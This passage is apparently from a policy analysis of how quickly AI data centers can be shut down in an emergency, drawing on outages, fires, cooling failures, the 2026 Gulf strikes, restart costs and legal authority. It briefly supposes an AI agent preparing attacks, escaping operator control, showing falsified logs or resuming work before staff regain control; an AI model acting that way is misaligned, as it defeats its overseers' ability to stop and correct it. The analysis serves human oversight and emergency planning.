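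Whatever the exact cause, one person at the right point in a building seems to have shut down a data center that had batteries and a generator. The outage also shows why a person who turns off the power in an AI emergency should not be free to turn it straight back on. A hurried attempt to undo a mistake may cause more damage than the original power cut.

### Who can lawfully turn off the power

| Role | Usual part in a shutdown | Main limitation |
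|---|---|---|
| Facility engineers | Disconnect the racks from every power source and check that they are dead | Few may be on duty, and they may work for a contractor |
| Utility crews | Disconnect the site from the grid | They don't normally control batteries or generators on the customer's side |
| Firefighters | Have the power cut, or use the emergency controls, when there is a fire or danger to life | They are not usually trained electrical workers |
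| Officials with a court order | Tell the company what it must stop | They normally need the company's engineers to do it |

All four roles depend on facility engineers to some extent. Firefighters can press a marked button, but in a building without one they need the site's staff to tell them what to disconnect. The 2026 code should help a little. It now requires a sign next to the main disconnect showing where to disconnect the building's other energy sources, according to Electrical Contractor's *Modernizing the Code's Structure*. The sign would also help an official who arrives with an order but has never seen the building.

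Some sites have rules about who may press the emergency power-off button. According to UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off*, anyone who sees a danger in the server room must first contact the department's staff in the hallway outside, and may press any of the buttons at the exits if no staff are available. This works for dangers a bystander can recognize, such as smoke or an electric shock, but it wouldn't work for a dangerous AI system, because the room would look and sound normal.

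A planned power cut also involves people who aren't electricians. *Controls POR*, a procedure from Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory, lists at least seven people to call when a computer room loses power, including a duty electrician, specialists in databases, hardware, consoles, networks and operations, and the head of the operations department. The database specialist must come as soon as possible to shut down the databases before they are corrupted.

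### Why a campus takes longer than a room

A room may have one control, but a campus has many separate power systems. In the template from Challa and colleagues, a 200-megawatt site would have 14 halls and 80 power blocks, with 80 generators and 320 UPS modules. The electrical code also treats buildings separately. EC&M's *TIA Proposed for 2026 NEC Regarding Disconnecting Means* describes a proposed amendment on whether each building's disconnect should go inside or outside.

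Safety procedures add time at every block. After opening a switch, electricians lock it so that nobody can close it, attach a tag with their name, and test for voltage, because equipment can still be live when its switch is open. On large equipment, they often work in pairs and wear protective clothing. Skipping these steps could kill someone, so electricians may not work faster even if ordered to.

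A data center may have too few trained people on site, especially at night, because it needs little hands-on work in normal operation. Electricians from elsewhere need time to learn the site's layout and get past guards and locked doors. In a colocation building, they may also need access to several tenants' areas. Physical security slowed even Facebook's own engineers in 2021.

Heat also causes delay. Kaiser puts each liquid-cooled rack at 50 to 300 kilowatts. The chips stop producing heat when they lose power, but an EPO stops the cooling too, which leaves hot metal and coolant in the racks. In air-cooled halls, the aisles behind the servers have reached 66 degrees Celsius (150 degrees Fahrenheit) after cooling failures, according to Macaulay. If there is time, staff can stop the computing first and leave the cooling on until the racks are safe to work around.

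### How many people and hours

No published drill appears to show how long it takes to disconnect a whole AI campus by hand. A rough estimate is possible for a 200-megawatt campus built on the same template, under these assumptions:

- a team is two trained electricians, and five teams are available
- each of the 80 blocks takes a team 20 minutes to disconnect, lock and test, including the walk
- the teams need an hour to assemble and get in, and an hour for final checks
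- seven other people coordinate the work and look after data, networks and security

The total time is:

hours = 1 + (blocks × minutes per block ÷ 60 ÷ teams) + 1

For five teams, that is 1 + (80 × 20 ÷ 60 ÷ 5) + 1, or about 7.3 hours.

| Case | People | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One campus, two teams on a night shift | 11 | About 15 hours |
| One campus, five teams | 17 | About 7 hours |
| Fifty campuses at once, five teams each | 850 | About 7 hours |
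| Fifty campuses, ten at a time, with 12 hours' travel between them | 170 | About 85 hours |

Fifty campuses of this size would have 10 gigawatts of computing, nearly two-thirds of the total on Epoch AI's map. Shutting them all down at once takes no longer than shutting down one, but only if each site has its own trained people. If the same 170 people have to travel from site to site, the last campus shuts down three and a half days after the work begins.

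The most uncertain assumption is the 20 minutes per block. At 10 minutes, five teams would finish one campus in under 5 hours, and at 40 minutes they would need almost 13. At 20 minutes per block, a larger campus of 1,200 megawatts would take the same five teams about 34 hours. Operators that can open breakers from a control room could be much faster, provided they still trusted the computers that send those commands.

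These times are for making the whole campus safe and keeping it off. Most of the computing would stop earlier. If every hall had a working EPO control, one pair of staff who needed five minutes per hall could cut power to all 14 in 70 minutes. The electricians could then lock out the equipment after the AI system had stopped running. Leaving out the EPO controls to prevent accidents removes this option, unless the site has another quick way to disconnect a hall.

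## What fires, cooling failures and attacks on data centers show

Accidents and attacks sometimes stop a whole data center without warning, so they serve as natural experiments in emergency shutdown. They are becoming more common, or at least better recorded. The Energy Incident Register, a public database, lists 8 data center fires and power failures worldwide in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 in 2026 by mid-October, according to ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026).

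### A building that lost power in seven minutes

The best-documented sudden power loss of 2026 happened in one of the three availability zones of Google's London cloud region. At 6:53 a.m. on October 20, an underground cable fault cut the grid supply to a data center there. The generators failed to start, leaving only batteries that could carry the load for about five minutes.

Google Cloud (2026) explains that staff had disconnected one of the building's two grid feeds for repairs. The generator controls measured voltage on the grid side of the open breaker, where the cable was still live, so they detected a normal supply. Staff tried to switch to another source remotely, but the same fault prevented it. At 7:00 the batteries ran out and the halls lost power.

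Seven minutes is within the range expected for a site with batteries but no generators. It is a poor guide to an ordinary grid cut, because the generators normally work. An operator who kept the generators off could probably shut down a similar building about as quickly.

Work began moving to the other two zones at 7:09 and soon overloaded them. Dataflow, a Google service that processes large datasets, sent new batch jobs elsewhere within about a minute. Some databases took up to 95 minutes to begin failover, and some customers could not start replacement machines because the neighboring zones were short of capacity.

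Dataflow jobs in the zone that lost power did not respond to users' cancellation requests until the zone came back. Power returned to the halls at 8:20, and by 8:40 Google's software was rescheduling jobs. Someone who cuts the power before canceling a dangerous job may therefore have only minutes to cancel it when the power returns.

Customers waited much longer than 20 minutes because the sudden loss of power had left many storage devices in an inconsistent state, and Google held back other services while it repaired them. The 80-minute power loss disrupted service for 6 hours and 8 minutes. At 1:08 p.m., 99.5 percent of virtual machines were working again.

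### How quickly a hall overheats

A data center can also stop while it still has electricity, because a hall starts to warm as soon as its cooling fails. A simple formula gives the time available:

time = heat capacity × temperature rise ÷ heat output

Heat capacity is the energy needed to warm something by one degree Celsius. It is about 1.2 kilojoules for a cubic meter of air, 0.45 for a kilogram of metal and 4.19 for a kilogram of water. A 10-kilowatt rack gives off 10 kilojoules of heat per second.

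The table uses assumed weights for the equipment and coolant, and 15 cubic meters of air for the ordinary rack. The AI rack produces 140 kilowatts, like those in Microsoft's Fairwater design.

| Rack | What absorbs the heat | Heat capacity (kilojoules per degree) | Time to warm by 20 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 10 kilowatts | Air only | 18 | 36 seconds |
| Ordinary, 10 kilowatts | Air and 800 kg of equipment | 378 | 13 minutes |
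| AI, 140 kilowatts | 1,400 kg of equipment and 200 kg of coolant | 1,468 | 3.5 minutes |
| AI, with a reserve of chilled water | The same, plus 1,000 kg of water | 5,658 | 13 minutes |

The AI figures apply only while the pumps keep moving coolant past the chips. If the pumps stop, heat can't spread through the rack fast enough to help. Suppose a chip gives off 1.2 kilowatts, and the metal plate on top of it and the coolant trapped inside the plate together absorb 0.8 kilojoules per degree. The plate would warm by 30 degrees in 20 seconds.

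If cooling failed completely in a liquid-cooled AI hall, the chips' built-in overheating protection could therefore stop most computing within a few minutes, without anyone ordering it.

Ordinary halls can last much longer without cooling than the formula suggests. On July 15, 2026, Pacific time, a voltage drop lasting three milliseconds knocked out cooling at a data center Google uses in the Netherlands. According to Google Cloud, network switches passed 60 degrees after 41 minutes, and six storage clusters shut down automatically after 68 minutes. The air reached 44 degrees, above the safe limit, after just over two hours. The walls and floor probably absorbed some of the heat, and one row of servers had already lost power.

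Staff began turning off the remaining servers and network equipment about half an hour after the air passed the limit. They finished 3 hours and 31 minutes after the original fault, having shut down only the machines they could still reach. Heat can disable the network that staff need to send shutdown commands, so waiting makes an orderly shutdown harder. Google has since been working to make the automatic shutdown respond better when a hall heats up quickly.

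Cooling came back after 4 hours and 41 minutes, but the last customer's server was not healthy until more than 11 hours later. The outage affected only three specialized services. Google did not mention any effect on its main virtual machine service in its incident report.

#### Virginia, Illinois and Brookhaven

A larger cooling failure hit an AWS zone in Northern Virginia on May 7, 2026. In a statement quoted by Machine Herald (2026), AWS said servers shut down automatically to protect their hardware when they got too hot. Customers' machines began to fail at 4:20 p.m. Pacific time, and AWS had restored power to some equipment by 9:12 p.m., according to an AWS notice copied by IsDown (2026). Full cooling returned the next afternoon.

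AWS moved traffic to other zones, but the failure still halted trading on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, as The Stack reported. Couchbase's *Performance Degradation in AWS US-EAST-1 (AZ use1-az4)* (2026) shows that AWS marked the event resolved about 30 hours after it began, with a few machines still impaired. These notices don't state when the cooling failed, so they can't be used to check the heat calculation.

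Markets run by CME Group, a large futures exchange, had closed for a similar reason in November 2025. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that staff and contractors at CyrusOne's data center in Aurora, Illinois, failed to follow the procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather. The cooling system became overloaded, and trading stopped for more than 10 hours.

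CME had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it because early information suggested that the outage would be short, according to *CyrusOne Adds Backup Cooling After CME Trading Outage* from the news aggregator Particle.news. CME's failover evidently depended on a human decision, so losing one building stopped a service that could have continued elsewhere. An official should not expect losing one building to stop a service with automatic failover. CyrusOne later added more backup cooling, Dey reported.

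Backup equipment can also cause a cooling failure. Slides from Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a US research center, describe a fault in an uninterruptible power supply that stopped all the chillers and water pumps. The diesel generators started, but the hall still overheated, and staff turned off computers to reduce the heat.

When temperatures in London reached about 40 degrees Celsius on July 19, 2022, cooling failed at data centers used by Google and Oracle. Google turned off some machines to protect them, and most of its affected services were back by the next day.

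### Fires and the machines that staff turn off

On September 26, 2025, a lithium battery exploded while workers were replacing UPS batteries at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon. The fire started at about 8:20 p.m. and burned for almost 22 hours.

The fire directly damaged 96 of the site's 647 government systems, and staff shut down the other 551 as a precaution, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*. This was one of the largest deliberate shutdowns on record at a single site. Public accounts don't include the time when staff turned off the last system, but all 647 were down the next day.

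The undamaged systems were slow to return. On September 27, the server room was still too hot for restoration work to begin, the center's director said in Korea Daily's *Operations remain halted for 647 government systems after data center fire*. Workers had to remove 384 burned batteries and restore the air conditioning. By the morning of September 29, 47 of the 647 systems were running (Asia Business Daily's *As of the morning of the 29th, 47 out of 647 systems*).

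By the thirteenth day, 167 systems had been restored, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%... 167 Systems Recovered* (2025). At least 384 systems that the fire had not directly damaged were still off. The director suggested that smoke, heat and the rapid loss of power might have harmed sensitive parts (Asia Business Daily's *No Major Chaos, but Public Anxiety Grows Amid Slow Recovery*).

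The South Korean government planned to use its data center in Daegu to rebuild the 96 damaged systems and expected this to take about a month, according to Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (2025). The Daegu center had no copies of the systems that could take over within minutes. By October 23, about 450 of 709 affected services were running again, according to W.Media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025), which used a later and higher count of the services.

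Earlier fires also forced operators to turn off equipment that was not burning. In March 2021, a fire destroyed one building at the French hosting company OVHcloud's site in Strasbourg and damaged another. The company turned off the site's other two buildings. The local fire service found that the site had no single control for cutting all its electricity, and that doing so took about three hours. Some customers without backups elsewhere lost their data permanently.

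A battery fire in October 2022 stopped a South Korean data center run by SK C&C. The operator cut all power about an hour and a half after the fire began, so that firefighters could use water safely. Kakao, whose messaging app most South Koreans use, had about 32,000 servers there and needed 127.5 hours to restore its last services. Naver, another tenant, had its main data center elsewhere and recovered much faster because it was better able to move its work to other sites.

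In April 2023, cooling water leaked into a battery room at a Paris data center used by Google, and a fire followed. The accident disrupted Google's whole Paris cloud region at first, and parts of one zone stayed offline for more than a week.

The effect can be much smaller when a site mainly carries traffic. A fire in Delhi in June 2026 led to an emergency shutdown of network equipment that Google kept in another company's data center. Google rerouted the traffic, and users in several Indian cities had slower connections but no complete outage, according to The Pioneer's *Google Cloud services hit by disruptions after fire at Delhi data centre* (2026). The Irish Times' *Even the cloud cannot solve everything* (2026) reports that another company feared it had lost more than 20 years of business data in the fire.

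### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

The March 2026 strikes on AWS are the closest recent example of several sites stopping at nearly the same time. According to Reuters, quoted in The Nation's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, they were the first known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data center.

The first strike came on March 1, the day after the US-Israeli war on Iran began. At around 4:30 p.m. local time, what AWS at first called "objects" hit a data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. The fire department cut power to the building and its generators, according to AWS's notice in CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*. The power problem began at 4:51 p.m., about 20 minutes after the strike, according to the status log in Pingoru's *Alkira incident* (2026).

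AWS initially expected to restore the connection in several hours and said the other two zones in the country were working normally. By the next day a second zone was also down. With two of the three zones badly affected, customers' attempts to store and retrieve data often failed across the region, according to an AWS notice quoted by Baxtel.

Problems in Bahrain began about 17 hours after the first strike, according to the times in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). AWS then confirmed that drones had directly hit two sites in the Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to survive, according to a statement copied by Sentivel. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later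 in March.

AWS told customers to move to other regions, and many did so quickly. Within days the ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery company Talabat were working again. The news site EnterpriseAM moved to another AWS region and restored missing data by hand from its own systems.

The buildings recovered far less well. At the end of April, AWS still expected repairs to take several months and listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September, AWS said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones. According to an AWS statement quoted in Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026), most customers had by then re-established operations elsewhere from backups or data they could still reach.

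The strikes made some data permanently inaccessible, but most of the customers' work continued in other countries. Even physically destroying two regions might therefore not stop an AI model if its developer has copies in several regions.

### The cases compared

"Halt" here means the point at which the affected computers or equipment had stopped, even if the service continued from another site.

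| Event and cause | First fault to halt | What kept running or moved | Losses and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVHcloud, Strasbourg, March 2021 (fire) | About 3 hours to cut all power | OVHcloud's sites in other cities | One building destroyed; some data lost permanently |
| SK C&C, South Korea, October 2022 (battery fire) | About 1.5 hours to cut all power | Much of Naver's work, little of Kakao's | 127.5 hours until Kakao's last services returned |
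| Google, London, July 2022 (heat) | Unclear | Other zones | Most services back the next day |
| Google, Paris, April 2023 (water leak and fire) | Unclear | Other zones, after an early disruption | Parts of one zone offline for more than a week |
| South Korean government, September 2025 (battery fire) | By the next day | None of the site's 647 systems | 96 systems damaged; about a quarter back by day 13 |
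| CyrusOne, Illinois, November 2025 (cooling failure) | Unclear | CME did not use its backup site | Markets closed for more than 10 hours |
| AWS, Gulf, March 2026 (drone strikes) | About 20 minutes at the first site | Most customers moved to other regions | Some data lost permanently; Bahrain still offline in September |
| AWS, Virginia, May 2026 (cooling failure) | Unclear | Traffic moved to other zones | Mostly resolved in about 30 hours |
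| Google's network site, Delhi, June 2026 (fire) | Unclear | Traffic moved to other sites | Slower connections; another company feared data loss |
| Google, Netherlands, July 2026 (cooling failure) | 3 h 31 min for reachable machines | Apparently Google's main services | Last customer's server back after about 16 hours |
| Google, London, October 2026 (power failure) | 7 minutes | Work moved to two other zones and overloaded them | 6 h 8 min until most machines recovered |

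### From one lost site to many stopped ones

In nearly all these cases, the staff wanted to keep the computers running. A willing operator could have stopped them sooner, so the times are most useful for judging what an unwilling or unprepared operator might do. In London, staff connected another grid supply an hour after the cable fault. An operator that opposed a shutdown order could do the same, unless someone with authority over the site prevented it.

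The sample also exaggerates how often a site stops when it loses grid power, because a data center that switches smoothly to its generators rarely makes the news. When data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power in July 2026, there was no widely reported loss of cloud services. Google's London failure is better known because the backup did not work.

Results from one site don't extend easily to many. Suppose a planned method has a 90 percent chance of stopping any given site within ten minutes, and the outcome at each site is independent of the others. The chance of stopping every site in time is:

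10 sites: 0.9^10 = 35 percent

50 sites: 0.9^50 = 0.5 percent

Companies use similar equipment in many buildings, so a shared fault could make a shutdown succeed or fail at many sites together. After the London failure, Google began checking generator controls at other sites with a similar layout. None of these incidents is a test of whether outcomes would be linked across many sites, since even the Gulf strikes affected only a few sites over about a day.

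A deliberate halt of every site would stop work more completely than the accidents did, because the work could not move to other sites. Google's two surviving London zones struggled to absorb the load from one building, and AWS customers in the Gulf relied on regions far from the war. If other regions had stopped too, most of that work would have stopped. Unlike an accident, though, a deliberate halt would require its organizers to reach all the operators at about the same time.

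Most of the affected computers were also ordinary servers for banks, governments, exchanges and websites, not the dense clusters that train frontier AI models. A grid or cooling failure would probably stop a training cluster sooner than ordinary servers. A trained model that serves users is more like the ordinary services in the table.

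## Restarting a halted fleet and what it costs

After closing the main breaker, staff still have to restore a halted data center in order, from the electrical supply to the customers' work. This adds hours to the outage from any shutdown.

### Power and cooling

Electricians first inspect the equipment for damage and make sure nobody is still working on it. They normally remove only the locks they attached, so the people who shut the site down may need to come back. The electricians then restore power, starting at the substation and ending at the racks. Large transformers draw a surge of current when they first receive power, so closing the breakers one at a time is safer.

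The 200-megawatt campus in the earlier estimate has 80 power blocks. At an assumed five minutes per block, one team would need 6 hours and 40 minutes to re-energize them all, and five teams would need 80 minutes.

The grid may not be able to supply the load that quickly. A sudden rise in demand lowers the grid's frequency, and power plants that shut down during the halt may need hours to start again. Large sites therefore have to return on a schedule agreed with the grid operator. Suppose 50 such campuses on one grid together need 10,000 megawatts, and the operator allows 500 megawatts to reconnect every ten minutes. The last group would reconnect 3 hours and 10 minutes after the first.

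Turning the racks back on restores only part of the load. Idle chips use much less electricity than busy ones, so demand jumps again when a large training run resumes. The restart schedule has to set when large jobs start as well as when breakers close.

Cooling has to be running before the servers start. A sample checklist from GÉANT, which connects Europe's research networks, begins with cooling and monitoring and lists a contact for each step. ACHR News' *The Heat Is On but the CRACs Are Off Now What* notes that the time to restore cooling includes moving the load to generators and restarting the chillers. Its example used racks of 1.5 to 4.5 kilowatts, which give staff some time to correct mistakes. A 140-kilowatt AI rack produces at least 31 times as much heat, so if it starts before the chillers are ready, it could shut down again within minutes.

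### Network, storage and identity services

Staff next need a way to reach the servers. According to Mass Open Cloud's *MGHPCC Power On After Shutdown* (2022), staff at a shared research data center in Massachusetts begin with the gateways and the private network that give them remote access. They then start the servers that assign network addresses, followed by all the storage servers together, and then the cloud software that depends on the storage. If a server's management controller has lost its settings, staff have to look up the controller's new address before they can control it.

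Identity services check who is making a request, and many other services can't start normally without them. That creates a risk of circular dependencies, in which neither of two services can start without the other. For example, a storage system might check logins with an identity service that keeps its data on that same system.

The University of Tennessee at Martin has a milder version of this problem. It manages its virtual machines with a program called vCenter, which is itself a virtual machine on one of the servers it manages. UT Martin's *Datacenter Cold Start Procedures* (2020) directs staff to log in to each server to find vCenter, start it, and sign in with its built-in administrator account. The university's directory and name servers start only after that.

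A cloud provider can prepare for circular dependencies in much the same way, with emergency accounts that work without the identity service and a list of addresses to use when the name servers are down. Engineers can often use services in another region to recover from an ordinary outage, but those services are also off after a halt of the whole fleet, so an unnoticed dependency could add hours to the restart.

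Each step also involves repairs. OpenStack's *Handling a Complete Failure*, a guide for operators of the open-source cloud software, recommends checking a database's integrity just after starting it. It also recommends comparing the cloud's records with the virtual machines on each server and fixing any mismatches.

The guide's example of a restart order would be dangerous after an AI emergency. It restores customers' virtual machines fifth, while the identity service has priority 15 and the interface that accepts commands to start and stop machines has priority 99. This order makes sense after a power failure, when customers want their machines back quickly. But if one of those machines had been running a dangerous agent, the agent could be working again before staff could stop it through the usual interface. In that case, staff should restore the controls first and keep the suspect machines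 off.

### Damage to equipment

There is little good evidence on how often an abrupt power loss permanently damages computers. Accounts of the British Airways and South Korean outages mention electrical damage as a known or possible problem, but don't show how many parts failed because of the power loss alone.

There is better evidence that AI computing wears out electrical equipment in normal use. During training, huge numbers of chips start and pause together, so a site's power demand rises and falls sharply. Malik (2026), in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers*, reports that batteries, generators and cooling systems are failing or wearing out far sooner than expected. Shannon Miller, who runs the power company Mainspring Energy, told Malik that half the demand of a one-gigawatt site can switch on and off every few seconds.

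A condensed version of the report, allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026), describes cracks in gas turbines at the Colossus site in Memphis and broken cranks on gas engines elsewhere. Some batteries installed to smooth the swings have needed replacing within months or weeks. The head of UL Solutions warned that worn equipment can also cause an arc flash, in which current jumps between conductors, and destroy AI chips, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese summary of the story.

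At a site that already has such swings every few seconds, one shutdown probably adds little wear. The greater risk is that worn equipment fails during the shutdown or restart. Weak batteries could run out before staff finish an orderly shutdown, and a damaged generator or pump could delay the restart.

### What a training run loses

A training run that stops abruptly has to repeat the work it did after its last checkpoint. According to *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, the time lost this way is the number of steps since the checkpoint multiplied by the time per step. A stop is equally likely at any point between two checkpoints, so on average:

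expected loss = ½ × checkpoint interval + restart time

Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, or about nine a day in total with eight chips per server. Hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions. Despite them, the job spent 95 to 97 percent of its time training.

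Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips, and a conventional restart of the whole run takes up to 10 minutes. Just starting the connections between chips takes about 200 seconds at 98,000 chips, compared with 17 seconds at 16,000. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds.

Meta divides the training run into groups of thousands of chips, so that if one group fails, the others continue and the failed group later copies their current state. This raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 percent. It doesn't help after a full shutdown, because no working group is left to copy from. *FailBench* (2026) also lists keeping backup copies in the memory of other machines, but these are lost too if every machine loses power.

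The run then has to return to its last checkpoint in permanent storage. Meta typically saves one every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. With a 10-minute restart, the expected loss is:

½ × 33.3 + 10 = 26.7 minutes

An index of H100 chip rental prices from the research firm SemiAnalysis stood at $2.82 an hour in March 2026. At that price, renting 100,000 chips costs $282,000 an hour, or $4,700 a minute.

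| How a 100,000-chip run stops | Chip time lost | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Just after saving a checkpoint | 10 minutes | $47,000 |
| At a random moment | 26.7 minutes | $125,000 |
| Just before the next checkpoint | 43.3 minutes | $204,000 |
| At a random moment, followed by 24 hours off | 24 hours 27 minutes | $6.9 million |

Lost work is a small part of the cost of a shutdown. If the chips stay off for a day, idle time accounts for 98 percent of the total. Each extra hour offline costs more than twice as much as the work lost in an average abrupt stop, so a slow electrical restart matters much more than an old checkpoint.

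Other developers may restart more slowly than Meta, which has spent heavily on this problem. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which starting the connections took 1,000 seconds with only 2,048 chips. FailBench found no published study comparing the recovery methods on the same cluster with the same failures.

Developers could reduce the repeated work by saving more often, but saving also takes time. *SPARe* (2026) gives a formula for the interval that keeps a run working for the largest share of the time:

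best interval = save time + √(save time² + 2 × save time × (time between failures + restart time))

With an assumed save time of 30 seconds, Meta's failure and restart times give a checkpoint interval of about 5.8 minutes. Meta can presumably wait 33 minutes between checkpoints because its method rarely needs them. A technique that reduces the computing time lost to single failures can therefore slightly increase the time lost to a complete stop.

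### The operator's loss

For a company that serves models to users, the main loss is revenue. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Anthropic earned $4 billion to $5 billion from running its models in 2025, or roughly half a million dollars an hour. Its hourly revenue is probably much higher now. The company wouldn't lose all the revenue from the hours it was down, because some customers would do their delayed work after the service returned.

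Wallstreetcn puts losses at AI data centers much higher, at up to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute. That is hard to reconcile with rental prices, because even the whole Colossus 2 campus would earn only about $69,000 a minute at $2.82 an hour for each H100 equivalent. The higher figure may include the value of the services that run on the chips, or apply only in extreme cases.

A one-day emergency shutdown would be expensive, but some operators already lose far more computing time than that. A person involved in financing told Bloomberg that some AI data centers are running only about 80 percent of the time, allAfrica reports, which amounts to about 73 days of lost operation a year.

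### Losses to everyone else

The operator's accounts leave out most of the harm to other users of a site, because standard contracts like AWS's limit what customers can recover. An hourly cost of downtime can also be misleading, because disruption can outlast the outage. British Airways' 15-minute outage, for example, led to days of disruption.

In the 2025 report that BRG cites, more than half of respondents said their latest significant outage cost over $100,000. If stopping a shared cloud region cost 5,000 business customers $100,000 each, the total would be $500 million. This estimate is rough, because many small customers would lose less and a bank that couldn't process payments on a payday might lose far more.

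Harm to patients should be counted separately from financial losses, because a refund can't make up for it. A hospital that can't open its records may have to delay treatment or send ambulances elsewhere. Officials should list such users separately and, if possible, move their workloads before stopping a site. They should also avoid switching off failover for everyone to keep one AI system from restarting, because hospitals may depend on failover.

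### When a shutdown is worth its cost

A simple rule compares the expected benefit of a shutdown with its cost. Stopping is worthwhile if:

probability of harm × harm avoided > cost of the shutdown

Dividing the cost by the harm avoided gives the lowest probability that would justify acting.

Suppose a monitor reports that an agent in a 100,000-chip training run may be preparing to attack hospitals and companies. If the report is right, stopping the run immediately would prevent $1 billion of damage. Halting the run for 24 hours costs about $7 million, while saving a checkpoint and then pausing for half an hour costs about $190,000, including the restart. If the agent were running in the shared cloud region instead, a day's halt would cost $500 million.

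| Action | Cost | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Half-hour pause of the run | $190,000 | 0.02% |
| 24-hour halt of the training cluster | $7 million | 0.7% |
| 24-hour halt of a shared region | $500 million | 50% |

If the shutdown would prevent only half the damage, perhaps because copies exist elsewhere, these probabilities double. Stopping the shared region would then never be worthwhile in this example.

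The rule also has to work when the monitor is often wrong. Suppose a real attack begins on one day in 1,000, and the monitor detects 80 percent of attacks but raises a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary days. In 10,000 days, it would detect eight attacks and raise about 100 false alarms, so only 7.4 percent of its alarms would be real.

That is still about ten times the probability that would justify halting the training cluster. Stopping the cluster for a day after each of the 108 alarms would cost about $760 million and prevent $8 billion of damage. False alarms would have to come on about 11 percent of ordinary days before the cost equaled the damage prevented. Stopping the shared region after every alarm would cost $54 billion, far more than the damage it would prevent.

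Pausing first makes false alarms much cheaper. If staff could always recognize a false alarm within half an hour, 100 of them would cost $19 million instead of $700 million. OpenAI's 30-minute limit follows similar logic, although its responders can investigate during that time before they pause anything.

These results depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If someone puts the possible harm at $1 trillion, a seven-in-a-million chance of it justifies a day's halt, so almost any alarm would justify one. People may also start to ignore a monitor that keeps stopping their work.

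The company and the public may disagree about whether to halt the cluster even if they use the same probability, because the company pays for the idle chips while the hospitals suffer most of the damage from an attack. If the company expected to bear only $50 million of the $1 billion in damage, halting would make financial sense for it only at a probability of 14 percent or more, so it would ignore the 7.4 percent alarm.

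### Orderly and abrupt stops

In an orderly stop, the operator saves a checkpoint, ends the jobs, closes the databases and then cuts the power. FailBench mentions methods that save a training run's state when the software detects that an interruption is coming. For the 100,000-chip run, saving the state before the stop would avoid repeating an average of 16.7 minutes of work, worth about $78,000.

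Saving work before a shutdown also gives a dangerous system more time. With a 7.4 percent chance of $1 billion in damage, the expected harm is $74 million. If the damage would build up evenly over a day, each minute of delay costs about $51,000, so an orderly stop is worthwhile only if it takes less than about a minute and a half. An attack that did most of its damage in the first few minutes would leave even less time.

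Google spent hours repairing storage devices after its London power failure in October 2026. Taking a few more minutes to shut down storage systems and databases properly could save every customer hours of disruption.

An operator may be able to stop the AI chips immediately while the storage stays on and shuts down in order. AI training halls that have battery backup for their storage but not for their chips already work this way when the grid fails.

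## Who has legal authority to order a shutdown

As of early December 2026, no U.S. federal law deals specifically with shutting down a dangerous AI system. An official who wants to stop one has to persuade a company to act, go to court, or rely on a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

### Why officials can't lawfully cut the power quickly

Colgan and colleagues found that if the US government concluded tomorrow that an AI system had escaped its operator's control and its electricity had to be cut, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut it quickly. They identify five failure modes, including the difficulty of finding the computers that run the system, backup power at the site, and uncertainty over which laws and institutions apply.

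The legal problem is worst when nobody in charge of an AI system can or will stop it. If a criminal misuses the system or it breaks down, officials can find an owner and order them to act. After a loss of control, the owner may have no working controls, or may be looking at falsified logs that show nothing wrong. Officials may also disagree about whether the system is out of control.

Colgan and colleagues think people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a catastrophe that threatened civilization, but they are concerned about a moderately dangerous system, such as an agent extorting money from a few hundred organizations.

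This finding applies only to electricity. Federal officials can sometimes stop a model by other means. In June 2026, a federal order led Anthropic to take two of its models out of service within a day.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

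Anthropic received the letter that afternoon and took both models offline the same day, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that it also cut off its American customers to be sure of complying. The Commerce Department ended the order on June 30, 18 days after issuing it (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

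Commerce's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company confidentially that it needs a license for a particular export. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to nearly all foreigners. It also treated access to a model as an export of the model. But a user who sends a question and receives an answer never sees the weights, and Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

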